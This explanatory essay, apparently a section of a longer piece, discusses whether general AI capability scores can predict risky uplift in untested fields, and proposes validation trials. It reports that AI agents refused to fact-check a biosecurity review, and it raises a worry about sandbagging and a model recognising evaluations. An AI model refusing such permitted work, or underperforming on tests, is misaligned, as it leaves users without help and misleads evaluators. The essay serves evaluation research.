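Suppose a sports club gives its members a general fitness test. Fitness helps in most sports, so if everyone's scores rose sharply, the club could reasonably expect better results in many of them, including some it had never coached. But a fit runner may be unable to swim, and the club couldn't tell from the test whether to buy helmets or life jackets.

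The same two points apply to AI models. The argument for a general test is that it needs no threat model, so it can detect a change in ability that would matter in a field nobody has considered. Mirror life would not have been on anyone's list in 2022, but its risks depend on abilities that a general test might measure, such as combining knowledge from several sciences. A sudden rise in scores could prompt a developer to consult more widely before release, and a false alarm would take up only some specialists' time.

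The argument against using general tests this way is that the obstacles to acting on advice differ by field. A mathematician needs little equipment, while a chemist needs a laboratory. A farm adviser has to know the local soil, pests and regulations, which may not be written down anywhere. A model with a given general score could therefore help a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another.

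A general score also doesn't show a developer which safeguard to build. Classifiers that screen conversations need a defined target, and a developer that knew only that its model was good at science might have to restrict all of science. Restrictions can be too broad even within a known domain. When Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review, nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner eventually did the work by hand. This objection to general scores is weaker for protections that don't depend on the subject, such as identity checks, staged release and better security around the model.

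A threshold for concern would be hard to set on a test of general scientific ability, because companies are trying to sell that ability and almost every new model will have more of it than the last. More specific tests have the same problem. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that it did not yet have a threshold for what would count as concerning on Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory project.

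Relying on one test would also make deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) more dangerous, because one misleading score could leave evaluators without a warning in any field. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worries that this could have affected its biological results, though more because of a general concern about sandbagging than anything in the scores.

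### What would show that a general score works

The disagreement can be written as a simple equation:

log U = a + b × S + f

Here U is the uplift ratio in some field, S is the model's general score, and a and b are constants that researchers would estimate from trials. The last term, f, covers everything specific to the field, including hands-on skill, equipment and local knowledge. A developer can estimate uplift in an untested field from the general score alone if f is about the same in every field, but if f varies a lot, the estimate could be much too high or much too low, and nobody would know which.

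In the invented bicycle trial, for example, people with a model were 1.6 times as likely to repair a bicycle. The same model, with the same general score, might be no use to people learning to ride a bicycle, because they mostly need practice. The two tasks would have very different values of f.

To find out how much f varies, researchers would need uplift trials on harmless tasks in a range of fields. They could fit the equation to all the fields but one, publish a prediction for the omitted field, and then compare it with the trial result there. Repeating this for each field would show how large the errors usually are. Because this estimate depends on the number of fields, 1,000 more volunteers in biology would help very little. Almost all the public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated concerned biological, chemical or related weapons, which is far too little variety to fit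 the equation.

The trials would also have to compare models of about the same age. Newer models tend to have higher general scores and to be more helpful, so the two will rise together even if the scores are a poor guide to helpfulness. The evidence would be more convincing if, among models released within the same few months, those with higher general scores gave people more help in the field that the researchers had left out.

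Good average accuracy wouldn't be enough, because one kind of error is much worse than the other. If the score predicts uplift that isn't there, the developer wastes some effort, but if it misses a field where the model helps a great deal, the developer may release the model without protection. Researchers would therefore have to report the worst misses as well as the typical error, and they would need to test a fair number of fields to have much chance of seeing a rare miss. Their results would still come from harmless tasks, so a developer would need separate evidence that they also hold for harmful ones.
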